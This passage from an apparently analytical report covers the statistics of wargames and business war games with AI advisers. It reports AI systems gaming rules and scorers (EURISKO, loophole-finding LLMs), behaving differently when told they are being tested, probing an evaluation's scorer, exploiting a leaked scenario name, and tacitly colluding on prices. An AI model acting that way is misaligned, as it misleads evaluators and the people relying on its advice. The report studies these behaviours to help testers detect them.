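| Blockade | 26 | How far each side could escalate, in 21 runs; players chose freely in the other five | Two of the five free games ended in general war |

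Only three of the 24 invasion runs used the assumptions that the designers thought most likely. China was clearly defeated in two of them and was heading for defeat in the third. But American aircraft losses ranged from 168 to 372, partly because one China team did not attack the bases in Japan. Three runs were therefore fairly informative about who would win but much less informative about the scale of losses.

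Most of the other runs used assumptions that favoured China. In all of these, a long-range American missile could not hit ships at sea, and most added at least three more handicaps. China still did not clearly win any of these runs. It won clearly only in two extreme scenarios, one in which the United States stayed out and one in which Japan closed its bases and American bombers could not take part effectively.

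Percentages calculated from these results would be unreliable because the run counts are inconsistent. Cancian and colleagues give the number of runs that favoured China as 19 in one place and 18 in another, but subtracting the other scenarios' runs from the total leaves only 17, and they list outcomes for 15. The blockade study has a smaller discrepancy. Its report lists 21 fixed-escalation runs, while CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) lists 19.

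The designers say their figures are not statistically significant projections, and they do not claim to have isolated causes. They often changed several assumptions at once, and the players also differed between runs. The designers rated the importance of each assumption by judgement. According to their summary, the rules stayed the same throughout, but a later chapter mentions slight changes after players gave feedback.

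League and Dawson found that most of the self-described analytic wargames they reviewed had too few control runs and did not adequately measure statistical significance. They consider these problems normal in the field and attribute them to real limits on resources, but add that other sciences would not accept them.

Another criticism of the invasion game was that all 24 runs left out nuclear weapons. Becca Wasser, a CNAS wargamer who took part, accepted that a narrow game is easier to manage, but pointed out that players no longer had to consider whether conventional attacks could lead to nuclear war (Insinna and Katz (2022), in *'A bloody mess' with 'terrible loss of life'*). More runs of the same game would not have addressed her concern, but changing the game helped. When the China teams had the option of using nuclear weapons, seven of the 15 did.

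### When small studies seem to disagree

The Heritage Foundation (2026) concluded from a tabletop exercise about a war over Taiwan that nuclear escalation could be contained below a large-scale strategic exchange. Three of CSIS's 15 nuclear games ended in such an exchange. The two results are compatible, because if one game in five ends that way, a single exercise has an 80% chance of not producing one.

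Results also differ on whether strikes on mainland China provoke a nuclear response, and this difference matters more because Cancian bases a recommendation on it. Cancian reports that such strikes did not provoke a nuclear response in the 15 games, and advises American planners to accept more risk in this area. But in one of the two exercises CNAS (2023) ran, the Red team fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at Guam in response to attacks on its mainland.

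One case in two exercises shows that some players respond this way, but it is almost no evidence of how often they would, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. The absence of a nuclear response in CSIS's 15 games is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if American forces had struck the mainland in every game, seeing no nuclear response would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 18%.

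Matthew Cancian (2025) warns in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* against inferring the probability of nuclear use from these games, because the players were operational commanders, and political leaders might hold back where commanders would not. The same caution should apply to the recommendation about mainland strikes.

### Twenty answers to one briefing

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, measured how much a language model's advice varies when it is given the same briefing repeatedly. They used the Taiwan Strait crisis that Lamparth and colleagues had given to human teams, but asked for advice in free text instead of offering a menu of options. Each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced 20 batches of 20 responses.

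One study compared every pair of answers using software that scores differences in meaning, where 0 means identical texts and 1 usually means unrelated ones. To calibrate the score, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Swapping in synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

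All five models exceeded that level, and GPT-4 varied most. In one pair of its answers, which scored 0.73, the first recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer and building international support. The second recommended spending $200 million on automated defences and allowing crews to use flares and sound cannons.

Reducing the randomness made answers vary less, but OpenAI's four models still gave substantively different answers at a low setting. With the randomness switched off, rewording the briefing without changing its meaning still produced different advice. Answers became more alike after the crisis narrowed to a specific incident, probably because there were fewer sensible options to recommend.

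The score treats all differences in meaning alike, but two answers can agree or disagree on whether to fire however closely the rest of their text matches. A tester should therefore also have people sort the answers by their main decision.

These models are now old, but newer ones can vary too. In Touchent's 2026 experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in some runs but not in others with identical instructions, while GPT-5.2 nearly always launched.

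The AI adviser's recommendation may depend partly on chance, which affects the blockade test before play starts. If the government asks the same question 20 times and the AI recommends convoys 12 times and inspections 8 times, calling convoys "the AI's plan" is misleading. The tester should ask the question repeatedly, in several wordings, and report the split along with the game's result.

### What 24 runs can show

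Suppose the tester can conduct 24 runs of the blockade scenario, 12 for each plan, with a different group playing each run. Plan A succeeds in 8 of its 12 runs and plan B in 4.

Plan A has succeeded twice as often as the other plan, but this is only weak evidence that it is better. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, two equally good plans would have about a 22% chance of producing a gap at least this large in either direction. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 5%, which would have required 9 successes against 3.

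Twelve runs per plan are too few to detect most differences, so that result does not show that the plans are equally good. If plan A's true success rate were 60% and plan B's 40%, a test of this size would detect the difference only about one time in ten. The table shows how many runs would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

| True success rates | Runs needed for each plan |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 10 |
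| 70% and 30% | 24 |
| 60% and 40% | 97 |
| 55% and 45% | 392 |

These figures come from the usual formula for comparing two percentages. Fisher's test requires slightly more runs. Players in the CSIS invasion game spent a day on each run. At that rate, the 194 runs in the third row would take about nine months, counting only working days, so a test with human players can realistically detect only large differences between plans.

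The risk of a rare disaster is even harder to estimate. If none of 24 runs of a plan ends in war, the true rate of war could still be nearly 12%, since a plan with that rate would have a 5% chance of producing no wars in 24 runs. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take 299 runs without a war.

All this assumes that runs are independent, which is rarely true when the same people play repeatedly. Cancian and colleagues note that after several games their core team tended to settle on the strategies it believed were best. Suppose four groups play six games each, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means games within a group are no more alike than games from different groups and 1 means a group's games always end the same way. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (games per group − 1) × correlation. In this example the divisor is 1 +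 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so the 24 runs provide about as much information as 10 independent ones.

With so little information, the upper limit on the rate of war after 24 peaceful runs rises from 12% to roughly 27%. More games with the same people would hardly help, because those four groups could never provide more information than about 13 independent runs (4 divided by 0.3), however often they played. The tester should spend any extra money on new players.

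### Getting more from the same number of runs

Having each group play both plans makes better use of the players, because a skilled or reckless group then affects both results. Suppose twelve groups do this, and plan A again succeeds 8 times and plan B 4 times. Four groups succeed with both plans, four fail with both, and four succeed only with plan A. Only the last four show a difference between the plans. If the plans were equally good, the chance of all four favouring the same plan would be 12.5%, compared with 22% for the unpaired test. If six groups succeeded only with plan A and none only with plan B, the chance would be about 3%.

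The staff should draw lots to decide which plan each group plays first, or which one it plays if it can play only once. They can also roll dice in advance for events that would affect both plans, such as a storm in the second week, and use the same results for both. Otherwise, only one plan might face the storm by chance.

The tester should also vary the assumptions systematically. Three probably matter most in the blockade: whether governments insure the tankers, whether a nearby country opens its ports to the allied navy, and whether Red's coastguard has orders to ram. With two settings for each, a factorial experiment like the one proposed for studying escalation would test both plans in all eight combinations, using 16 runs. If plan A fails in all four combinations without insurance and succeeds in all four with it, this suggests that the plan depends on insurance, which is more useful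 for the government to know than the plan's 50% success rate.

Larger versions are possible in principle, since statistical designs can estimate the separate effects of 25 assumptions in 28 runs, only four more than CSIS played. These designs work well only if the effects are large compared with the luck in each run and the assumptions don't interact. Cancian and colleagues found that two of their assumptions had a larger effect together than separately, so a tester would do better to choose a few assumptions and study them properly.

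### What thousands of runs cannot settle

Language models can make it practical to run a wargame many times. In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), the wargamer James Moorhouse describes running a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions, enemy actions and dice rolls before any people play. He suggests using these runs to find the branches that matter, then designing fewer human games around them. This approach is sensible because thousands of runs can show which assumptions change the winner, and may reveal a rare failure that would not appear in 24 runs.

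Running a game more times doesn't test whether it resembles the world. Suppose plan A fails only when the shipowners withdraw, and the umpire's table gives that a 40% chance. The plan will succeed in about 60% of runs, and with 10,000 runs the margin of error on that figure is about one percentage point. If real shipowners would withdraw 80% of the time, the plan's real chance of success is 20%, and nothing in the 10,000 results would reveal the mistake.

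Extra runs reduce only the error from chance, so their benefit shrinks quickly. With 24 runs and a success rate of 60%, the typical error from chance is 10 percentage points. If the game's assumptions typically put its results off by another 15 points, the combined error is about 18 points, since independent errors add as squares. Playing 10,000 runs, about 400 times as many, removes almost all the error from chance but still leaves a total of about 15 points.

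Errors in the assumptions can be much larger than the variation between runs. Cancian and colleagues describe an American air-to-air missile that hit its target 92% of the time in classified tests before the Air Force sent it to Vietnam, where it hit 13% of the time in combat. Running a simulation built on the test figure more times would not have corrected the error.

Runs can agree closely because they share the same assumptions. RAND's Baltic games used many different players, but Russian forces never needed more than 60 hours to reach the outskirts of the Estonian or Latvian capital. This is good evidence that the players could not find a way for the NATO forces then in place to hold out longer under the games' rules. But every game used RAND's assumptions about how well the Russian army would fight, which its researchers had reason to re-examine after the invasion of Ukraine.

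Thousands of runs with a single language model also share that model's tendencies. If the runs correlate at 0.3, then by the earlier formula they give no more information than about three runs by different players, however many there are. Even three is too high if people would play differently from any model. Once the tester has a few hundred model-played runs, a week spent asking shipowners whether they would sail will probably improve the estimate more than another ten thousand runs.

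## Checking whether the advice only fits the exercise

A plan can win ten thousand runs because it suits the game rather than the situation the game represents. Suppose the blockade rules restore every damaged warship at the start of each turn. An adviser could then recommend sailing the escorts through Red's fire repeatedly, and every run would support the plan even though no real navy could carry it out.

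Free repairs are a loophole in the rules. A plan can also look better than it is because the game leaves out some consequences, such as tanker crews refusing a second voyage after coming under fire on the first. It can use up all its resources on the last turn because the game ends there. It can also benefit from an umpire's habits. If an AI umpire lowers the risk of shooting whenever an order mentions the United Nations, a plan that mentions it every turn will look safe. Persuasive wording can also raise a plan's odds of success, as in matrix games.

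This can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers who train or select an adviser on its results in a game favour whatever the game rewards. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found the same problem in reasoning tasks, where models satisfied an automatic checker's assumptions without doing the intended reasoning.

### EURISKO's fleet

In the best-known case, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered a 1981 wargame tournament with a fleet that his program EURISKO had helped to design. The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on warships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Most of the skill lay in designing the fleet, because the designs largely decided the battles.

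Lenat writes in *Nature of Heuristics III* that he typed 146 concepts, such as armour and agility, into EURISKO and gave it a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the design, fought the new fleet against the old one in simulation, and turned the differences between winner and loser into rules of thumb for the next design. If several rules could explain a win, it built fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then tested those in battle too. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the total at about 10,000 battles, each taking 2 to 30 minutes.

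The resulting fleet had 96 ships. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, by collins355, reproduces the fleet list, which includes 75 slow missile ships with very thick armour, built inside hollowed-out asteroids because asteroids were cheap. Most opponents brought about twenty very large ships, each with one huge gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and the enemy with 15. After four exchanges, it had 46 and the enemy had 1. Most later opponents resigned within two rounds of combat, and Lenat, who had never played the game before, won the tournament.

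The game's designers had modelled it with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and concluded that about twenty giant ships were best. Testers should therefore not assume that the people who wrote a rulebook know which strategies work best under it.

### The rules that made it work

| Rule | How EURISKO's fleet used it |
|---|---|
| Enough armour makes a ship immune to energy guns | The main ships carried that much, which made many of the opponents' weapons useless |
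| Hits knock out weapons according to a fixed scheme | Most ships carried one laser just to absorb damage |
| A hit on the crew cuts it to the next lower power of ten | A ship that needed 99 people carried 101, so the first hit left it with 100 |
| Ships can withdraw for repairs while others hold the line | A tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit could hold the line alone |
| Winners get their whole fleet back before the next round | Losing 50 ships in a battle cost nothing |

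Lenat needed the repair rule only as a threat. His opponent's fleet in the final also had thick armour and few large guns. Lenat pointed out that if EURISKO started losing, he could leave the tiny ship in front, repair everything else and in effect restart the battle, as often as he liked. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

The last row of the table shows an omission as well as a loophole. With the listed crew of 131 each, fifty of the main ships would have carried about 6,500 people, and the tournament had no penalty for losing them.

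Some of the fleet's success may have had a sounder basis. Pete, in the forum thread *CT Only*, argues that the core of the fleet used the advantage that larger numbers have under Lanchester's equations, and that only the trick with the tiny ship went too far. Lenat was harsher, writing that the program had found "fortuitous interactions among rules" and that little of what it found might apply to real naval design. He thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because human players borrowed ideas that hold in real life and so never considered the strange designs.

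The organisers then changed the rules, including a ban on repairing damaged ships, which made many of EURISKO's best designs illegal or useless. Lenat ran the program again, and it won the 1982 tournament with a fleet made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour. According to Johnson, the final rules appeared only a week or so beforehand, and the program managed because some of its rules of thumb were general, such as choosing designs that were nearly, but not quite, extreme. The second win is good evidence that EURISKO could find fleets that could win under a given set of rules. It is not evidence that the 1981 fleet would have worked under different rules, because that fleet had depended on rules that no longer existed.

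### Where the accounts conflict

Lenat read EURISKO's results about every 12 hours of machine time, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He divided the credit for the win "about 60/40%" in his own favour, and added that neither he nor the program could have won without the other.

EURISKO's title of national champion is also doubtful. Lenat wrote that the win made it the top-ranked player in the United States, but *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post, lists three tournaments in 1981 with no play-off between the winners. According to both sources, the runner-up in Lenat's tournament had a similar fleet, so at least one other entrant had found much of the same design, apparently without EURISKO.

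Lenat describes a single tiny ship, but the fleet list has seven of that class. The list also gives the main ships a crew of 131, not 101, although a first hit would have cut either number to 100. Some players in Pete's thread question whether the fleet should have qualified, since it met the range requirement with external fuel tanks that ships could jettison. Others reply that the rules as written allowed this.

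The 1982 fleet is harder to judge because neither Pete nor the blogger could find a list of its ships. In one account, damaged ships destroyed themselves to spare the fleet a penalty, but a player in the thread says no published rule would have rewarded this. Better evidence may still appear. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the program and some Traveller files in a public archive in 2023, and another enthusiast has since got EURISKO running.

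### Loopholes and language models

EURISKO also exploited its own scoring. Johnson reports that one of its rules of thumb found the most valuable discoveries and listed itself as their creator, so the rule's rating kept rising although it did nothing useful.

Language models can find loopholes in more serious rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) took 32 real sets of regulations that institutions had later patched, removed the patches and built a simulation of each. One model proposed strategies, another worked out their results in the simulation, and training reinforced the strategies that scored well. The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the patches had closed, without any instruction to look for them.

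Training explains less of this than you would expect from the headline figure, because the untrained model found 54% of the loopholes when it was sampled many times. The loopholes were also public knowledge, so the model may have read about some of them. Still, the experiment resembles EURISKO's second tournament in that when Liu and colleagues patched a loophole, the search found subtler ones.

They also checked whether the model was exploiting the simulator's preferences instead of applying the regulations. The model could not reliably tell which of two plans the simulator would score higher, which suggests that it was not exploiting them. A wargame tester can adapt this check by testing whether the model can predict which of two plans an umpire would score higher.

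### Known last turns

Suppose two players can each cooperate or cheat in every round of a ten-round game. Each does better by cheating in the tenth round, because the other can't retaliate. Since both expect that, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People follow it only partway in laboratory games of this kind, where cooperation declines, usually to between 10% and 20% in the final round.

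*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models in 7,668 ten-round games. Some models still appealed to fairness in the final round, while others cheated regardless of the round or what the opponent did. A tester therefore can't assume that a known last turn affects every model equally. Deadlines also affected models unequally in *AI Arms and Influence*.

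Experimenters usually deal with this by ending the game at random. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then had a 75% chance of continuing after every round. Experimenters isolate the effect of expecting more play by comparing such games with matched ones that have a fixed end. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested language models on the same game with both kinds of ending.

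But players may misunderstand a random ending. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces an explanation in which Gemini calculated that a game with a 75% chance of ending after each round would last four rounds on average. The correct average is one and a third rounds, and an average of four would need a 25% chance. Before trusting the comparison, a tester should ask the players how long they expect the game to last.

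### Advisers that react to being tested

An adviser can also respond to being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a leader deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to change another government's policy. The briefing described each of five factors as low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100, ten times for each of the 32 combinations.

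The models did all this in two versions, making 12,800 judgements in total. The versions were identical except that one opened with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence cut average willingness to start the war from 20.7 to 7.3. Willingness fell in all 20 models, by between 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which dropped almost to zero.

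The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, and civilian victims had the largest effect on the other three. With it, civilian victims came first for 12 models and success for eight, mostly because other factors lost weight. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower spread of scores, the average weight on civilian victims had hardly changed, while the weight on success had fallen by about a third and the weight on domestic support by half. Military victims and economic cost also counted for less.

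Chupilkin concludes that the models react to evaluation but doesn't claim that they were deceiving anyone. The sentence that mentions a test also mentions human values, so a model could reasonably treat it as guidance on what to consider. The experiment can't separate the effect of that guidance from the effect of being tested. A third version announcing a test of strategic skill would help separate them.

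Either explanation is a problem for the blockade game. If the tester's request mentions a safety evaluation and the minister's doesn't, the game may test advice that the minister will never receive. Some agents also pay attention to how they are scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

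### The rule-change test

In a rule-change test, the tester replays a recommended plan with different rules, turn limits or umpires to see whether it still does well. Models are useful as players because each change needs a new batch of runs. The tester asks for the advice twice, first in the words a minister would use, without mentioning a test, and then with the test announced. If the recommendations differ, the tester plays both in the game.

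1. Freeze the plan. The tester records the orders, the original rules, the success rate under them, and how large a drop would count as a warning. The adviser may not revise the plan between versions, or the test will measure its skill at adapting, as the 1982 tournament did.

2. Hide or randomise the end. The simplest way is to tell players that the game may last four to ten turns, but stop after six as before, so that only their expectations change. To randomise the end, the tester can guarantee four turns and then roll a die after each turn, stopping on a 5 or 6. This also gives six turns on average. Longer runs give a plan more time to fail, so the tester should compare them with known-end runs of the same length.

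3. Change the umpire. A different model or a human panel judges the runs, and the tester checks whether the results move by more than the noise floor. The tester can also show the adviser pairs of plans that experts consider equally good and ask which one the original umpire would prefer. If the adviser is usually right, it may be able to write plans to suit that umpire.

4. Alter one abstraction at a time. An abstraction is a simplification in the game, such as instant repairs or crews who never refuse to sail. The tester makes repairs take two turns, replays the plan, restores the old rule and moves on to the crews. Changing both at once would leave the cause of any drop unclear.

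5. Reword the plan. As with Red's port threat, the tester submits the same orders in plain and in persuasive wording to see whether style changes the odds.

6. Use a scenario the adviser has not seen. This step tests the adviser more than the plan, since it has to write new orders for a new map with different names and figures. The tester must also keep the scenario's identity out of file names and software. In *CausalGame* (2026), a leak let agents discover the hidden name of their scenario, and 13 models repeated it in 20% to 62% of their final reports. Knowing the name raised their survival rate in the game by 18.5 percentage points on average.

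### What a drop in the success rate means

Suppose plan A, the escort plan, wins 160 of 200 model-played runs when the players know which turn is last. When they don't know, it wins 94 of another 200. Its success rate falls from 80% to 47%, a drop of 33 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 42. Luck alone is very unlikely to produce a drop that large, but the interval covers only this model's play, and another model might react differently.

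The next step is to read the records of the runs. Perhaps Blue won most of the known-end games by sending every escort close to Red's coast on the last turn, landing the fuel but losing the ships. In that case plan A was exploiting the game, because the island would need escorts the next day and the game ended before then.

The last turn might instead represent a real deadline. If the allied parliament's permission for the escorts expires on day 60 and both governments know it, they will plan around that date. Hiding the date removes a fact from the problem, so the lower success rate measures performance on a different problem. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrected a similar mistake. Its models cooperated in roughly 90% of moves in a 15-round game whose length they did not know. The first version compared this with the prediction for a game with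 a known end, which is that players always cheat. The corrected version withdrew that comparison, because cooperation can be rational when players don't know when the game will stop.

To help tell these cases apart, the tester can announce a last turn as before and then play two more without warning. If most of plan A's wins disappear because no escorts are left, the plan depended on the game stopping. If the wins hold, the drop has some other cause, such as players holding back ships when they did not know how long they would need them. The tester can repeat this check with models, because each run starts with no memory of the last one, but human players will be surprised only once.

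The tester should also test plan B, the inspection plan, with the same change. Suppose it wins 120 of 200 runs when the end is known and 110 of 200 when it is hidden. Plan A's 20-point lead has then become an 8-point deficit. The deficit could be chance, since its margin of error is about 10 points, but the lead is gone. If plan B had also lost 33 points, the hidden end would have made the game harder for both plans without changing their ranking.

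If the tester doubles the accuracy of Red's missiles and more convoys fail, the failures are not evidence that plan A exploited the old rule, because more accurate missiles would sink more real ships too. A drop in the plan's success rate points to exploitation when the new rule is at least as realistic as the old one and the plan's earlier wins depended on the difference between them. People can disagree about which rule is more realistic, as they did over the ships close to shore in Millennium Challenge, so the tester should use outside evidence to decide before seeing the new results.

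If plan A did exploit a rule, the tester corrects the rule and replays both plans. The adviser can then try again, but the tester needs to test its new plan with changes the adviser has not seen, since the corrected rulebook will have its own loopholes.

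## Business war games and the evidence for their value

A company that plays out a price cut in a war game and then makes it usually finds out within months how its rivals respond, whereas the tester in the blockade example may never learn how real shipowners would have behaved. Business should therefore be the easiest place to collect good evidence on whether games improve decisions, but hardly anyone has collected it.

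### How a company plays

A business war game divides managers into teams that play their own company's rivals and usually the company itself. *The Perception of Business Wargaming Results Among Strategic and Competitive Intelligence Community* (Kowalik, 2021) describes games of three or four rounds, in which other teams play customers, regulators and shareholders and assess each move. A control team (the equivalent of the White cell) or a computer model of the market then calculates the resulting sales and profits, which become the starting point for the next round. The game ends with recommendations to the company's board.

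Players in a business war game need to know more about a rival than its prices. For a semiconductor manufacturer's game, organisers compiled public information about competing companies' finances and managers (Center for Intelligence and Security Studies, *The Use of Business Wargaming to Assess a Business Strategy*), so that players could judge what each company could afford and what its managers might want to do.

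### One pricing round

Suppose companies A, B and C each sell 100,000 units a quarter at $100. A unit costs $70 to make, so each company earns $3 million. An AI adviser recommends that A cut its price to $90, and estimates that this would win 30,000 sales from each rival. A would then sell 160,000 units at a margin of $20 and earn $3.2 million.

The teams playing B and C now do their own calculations. Total demand stays at 300,000 units. If two companies charge $90, each sells 120,000 units and the third sells 60,000.

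| Companies charging $90 | A's profit | B's profit | C's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| A only | $3.2m | $2.1m | $2.1m |
| A and B | $2.4m | $2.4m | $1.8m |
| All three | $2.0m | $2.0m | $2.0m |

B's team cuts its price because it would earn $2.4 million instead of $2.1 million. C's team does the same to avoid being left with $1.8 million. A has lost a third of its profit, and would earn even less if it alone went back to $100.

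If B and C will either both hold their prices or both match A's cut, the cut is worth making only if A is more than 83% sure that they will hold. An analyst could work this out on a spreadsheet. The game adds people who decide for B and C, and its value depends on whether they decide as the real rivals would.

The result also depends on the market model. If the cut won only 25,000 customers from each rival, A would gain nothing even if no rival responded.

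### Experiments on rivals

A field experiment with two competing cinemas confirms that a rival's response can change the result of a discount. In *Competitive Price Targeting with Smartphone Coupons*, Dubé, Fang and colleagues (2017) used mobile coupons to vary both cinemas' prices at random. According to Chicago Booth's *Bargain-Hunting Households Can Beat Inflation*, when the cinema farther from the customer raised its discount from 40% to 60%, its sales rose by two to three percentage points if the nearer cinema offered nothing, but by less than one point if the nearer cinema offered even 20% off.

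Dubé and colleagues warn that an experiment can mislead managers if it holds a rival's actions fixed when the rival would respond to a permanent change. This supports the reasoning behind war games, but the study isn't evidence that the games work, because the researchers set both prices and nobody had to predict what a rival would choose.

Simply looking at rivals also seems to help. Kim (2025), in *The Value of Competitor Information*, ran an experiment with 3,218 personal care firms and gave a randomly chosen group their competitors' prices. Nearly half of that group had apparently not known them, although the information was easy to find. Firms that received the prices were more likely to change their decisions, mostly by moving closer to their competitors, and the changes appear to have improved performance.

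A company can get that benefit from a list of prices. A fair trial of war games would therefore have to give the comparison group the same research on rivals. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a benefit came from playing the game or from preparing for it.

The best evidence on play itself is still Green's role-plays of past conflicts, several of them in business. The role-plays forecast decisions better than unaided judgement did. Green did not measure whether companies that used such forecasts earned more.

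### A tournament with 2,200 entrants

The consultant Mark Chussil has collected an unusually large set of pricing decisions through his Top Pricer Tournament. *Predicting Competitors* (Chussil, 2010) describes how each entrant sets three years of prices for one of three identical companies in each of three industries, one shrinking, one mature and one growing fast.

Entrants in the Top Pricer Tournament cut, hold or raise the price in the first quarter, then choose one of 17 decision rules for the rest of that year and another choice from the same 17 for each of the next two years (Impact Pricing Podcast's *Top Pricer Tournament*). That gives 3 × 17 × 17 × 17, or 14,739, possible strategies. One well-known rule is tit for tat, which matches a rival's move.

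Chussil's *Can You Out-Strategize a Couple Thousand People?* reports that by September 2023, more than 2,200 people had entered and the program had run over 17 billion simulations. That total is roughly what results from playing every entry against every pair of other entries in all three industries, so it still reflects only the choices of 2,200 people and the assumptions of one program.

The most useful finding is how much the entrants disagreed. Among the first 250 or so, 57% opened in the mature industry by holding the price, and no opening move had a majority in the other two industries. Someone who knew the rivals' goals and always predicted the most popular move would still have been wrong between 33% and 63% of the time. Even with a 33% error rate, the chance that two independent rivals both hold their prices is only 45%, and company A needs 83%.

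Real rivals may be more predictable than the entrants. Chussil points out that the entrants had no past decisions to defend and no jobs to lose, while real managers often find it safer to do what their company has always done.

Chussil later compared the strategies of 884 entrants. Strategies that several people chose usually did better than those only one person chose, but the very best were unique (Chussil, *How the Very Best Strategists Decide*). He concludes that a company has to think differently from the crowd to beat it. The data support this only weakly, because about half the entries were unique. Unique strategies therefore made up at least two-thirds of the different strategies in play, so most of the best would probably be unique even if being different gave no advantage.

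Chussil wrote the program, but he admits in *When I Was Wrong* that his own results ranged from fairly good to below average. His strategies based on tit for tat did not come top. No human entry has matched the best strategies the program found, which is unsurprising because a computer can try all 14,739 strategies. He keeps the winning strategies secret to avoid influencing new entrants. That is reasonable, but outsiders can't check whether those strategies exploit a quirk of the market model, as EURISKO's fleet exploited the rules of its game.

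Chussil also sells the tournament to companies, and none of his published results compare entrants' later business decisions with those of people who never played. The tournament is good evidence that experienced people disagree about pricing, but not that playing makes them better at pricing.

### What users and sellers report

Surveys of users are weaker evidence, because they measure opinions. Kowalik emailed 12,566 addresses from the database of an association of competitive-intelligence professionals and received 227 replies, a response rate below 2%. Of those who replied, 99 had no practical experience of war games.

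Among respondents with an opinion, 86% agreed that games generate valuable insights, and 57% agreed that companies carry out the actions developed in them. Sixty-five percent agreed that the resulting improvements in competitive position bring measurable benefits, such as market share.

Other answers were less favourable. Of the 87 people who estimated what share of games seemed worth the effort when they ended, 46 put it below half. Of 99 respondents, 49 said the benefits fell short of expectations, and only 13 said they exceeded them. Kowalik suspects that the question about effort was faulty, since some benefits arrive later. But the delay also makes the favourable answers doubtful, because managers can rarely tell whether a game caused a rise in market share. Kowalik warns against generalising from the survey.

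For *Complementing Scenario Planning to the Strategic Value of Corporate War Gaming*, Azarcon and Grefalde (2026) interviewed 14 managers selected for their experience in strategy, scenario planning and war games. The managers said that games exposed blind spots and prepared them to act faster. Azarcon and Grefalde interviewed no comparison group, and they note in their review of earlier work that strong evidence of improved performance is rare.

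Much of the remaining evidence comes from people who sell or run games. Fortlane Partners' *Next level wargaming* promises that the method lets leaders find and close gaps in their strategy. BCG's *Pricing War Games* recommends games most for highly concentrated industries, which makes sense because each response matters more when there are few rivals. Neither firm supports its claims with a comparison group. Drawing on ten years of running games, Oriesek and Schwarz (2021) write in *Winning the uncertainty game* that leadership teams have become more willing to take part, which is evidence of demand but doesn't show that the games work.

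None of these sources compares the later performance of companies that played a war game with that of similar companies that did not, and no such study appears to exist. *Learning faster than the competition* points out that there is no generally accepted definition of a business war game. Researchers would therefore also have trouble pooling results from different companies.

### Language models as rivals

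A company could have language models play its competitors in a war game, but the models may set prices differently from human managers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pricing agents based on language models compete in markets with few sellers. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly because of concern about price wars. Seemingly harmless phrases in their instructions could substantially change how high prices went.

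*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) reports similar behaviour in markets where companies choose how much to produce. Prices moved back towards the competitive benchmark when some companies always chose the most profitable response to the others.

A tester can use the same idea as a check by playing the price cut first against language models, then against a program that always picks the most profitable response. In the example above, that program would match the cut. If A's plan succeeds only against the language models, its success may depend on how those models tend to respond. But if the real B and C use language models to set their prices, the models would be the more realistic opponents.

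*Market-Bench* (2026) extends the competition to buying stock and writing advertisements that help determine which customers see each company. A tester could use it to study plans that depend on more than price.

### Language models as chief executives

In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on moving money between a company's divisions. In each of 13 scenarios, the model received conflicting advice from four executives, such as a finance chief worried about cash and a marketing chief who saw a brief opportunity. A program scored the model's plan against several acceptable strategies.

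The models were better at writing plans that obeyed the rules (average scores from 79 to 93) than at judging how bold to be (58 to 70). Some followed a single adviser or ignored earlier decisions. Dai and colleagues ran each model only once per scenario, so small differences between models mean little. The five models included small and older ones, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

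The test had no live competitor, so it would not have caught the mistake in A's price cut. According to Dai and colleagues, other recent studies find that leading models can write coherent business strategies but struggle to respond to competitors and adapt as conditions change. If so, a model may write a convincing case for the $90 price and still overlook how B and C would respond.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs (2026)* objects that business simulations test performance only against known payoffs. It uses a tournament in which people and models predict the outcomes of live ventures before they are known. This tests foresight much more directly than measuring simulated profit does, although a good forecaster may still give bad advice.

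### Scoring a game against the market

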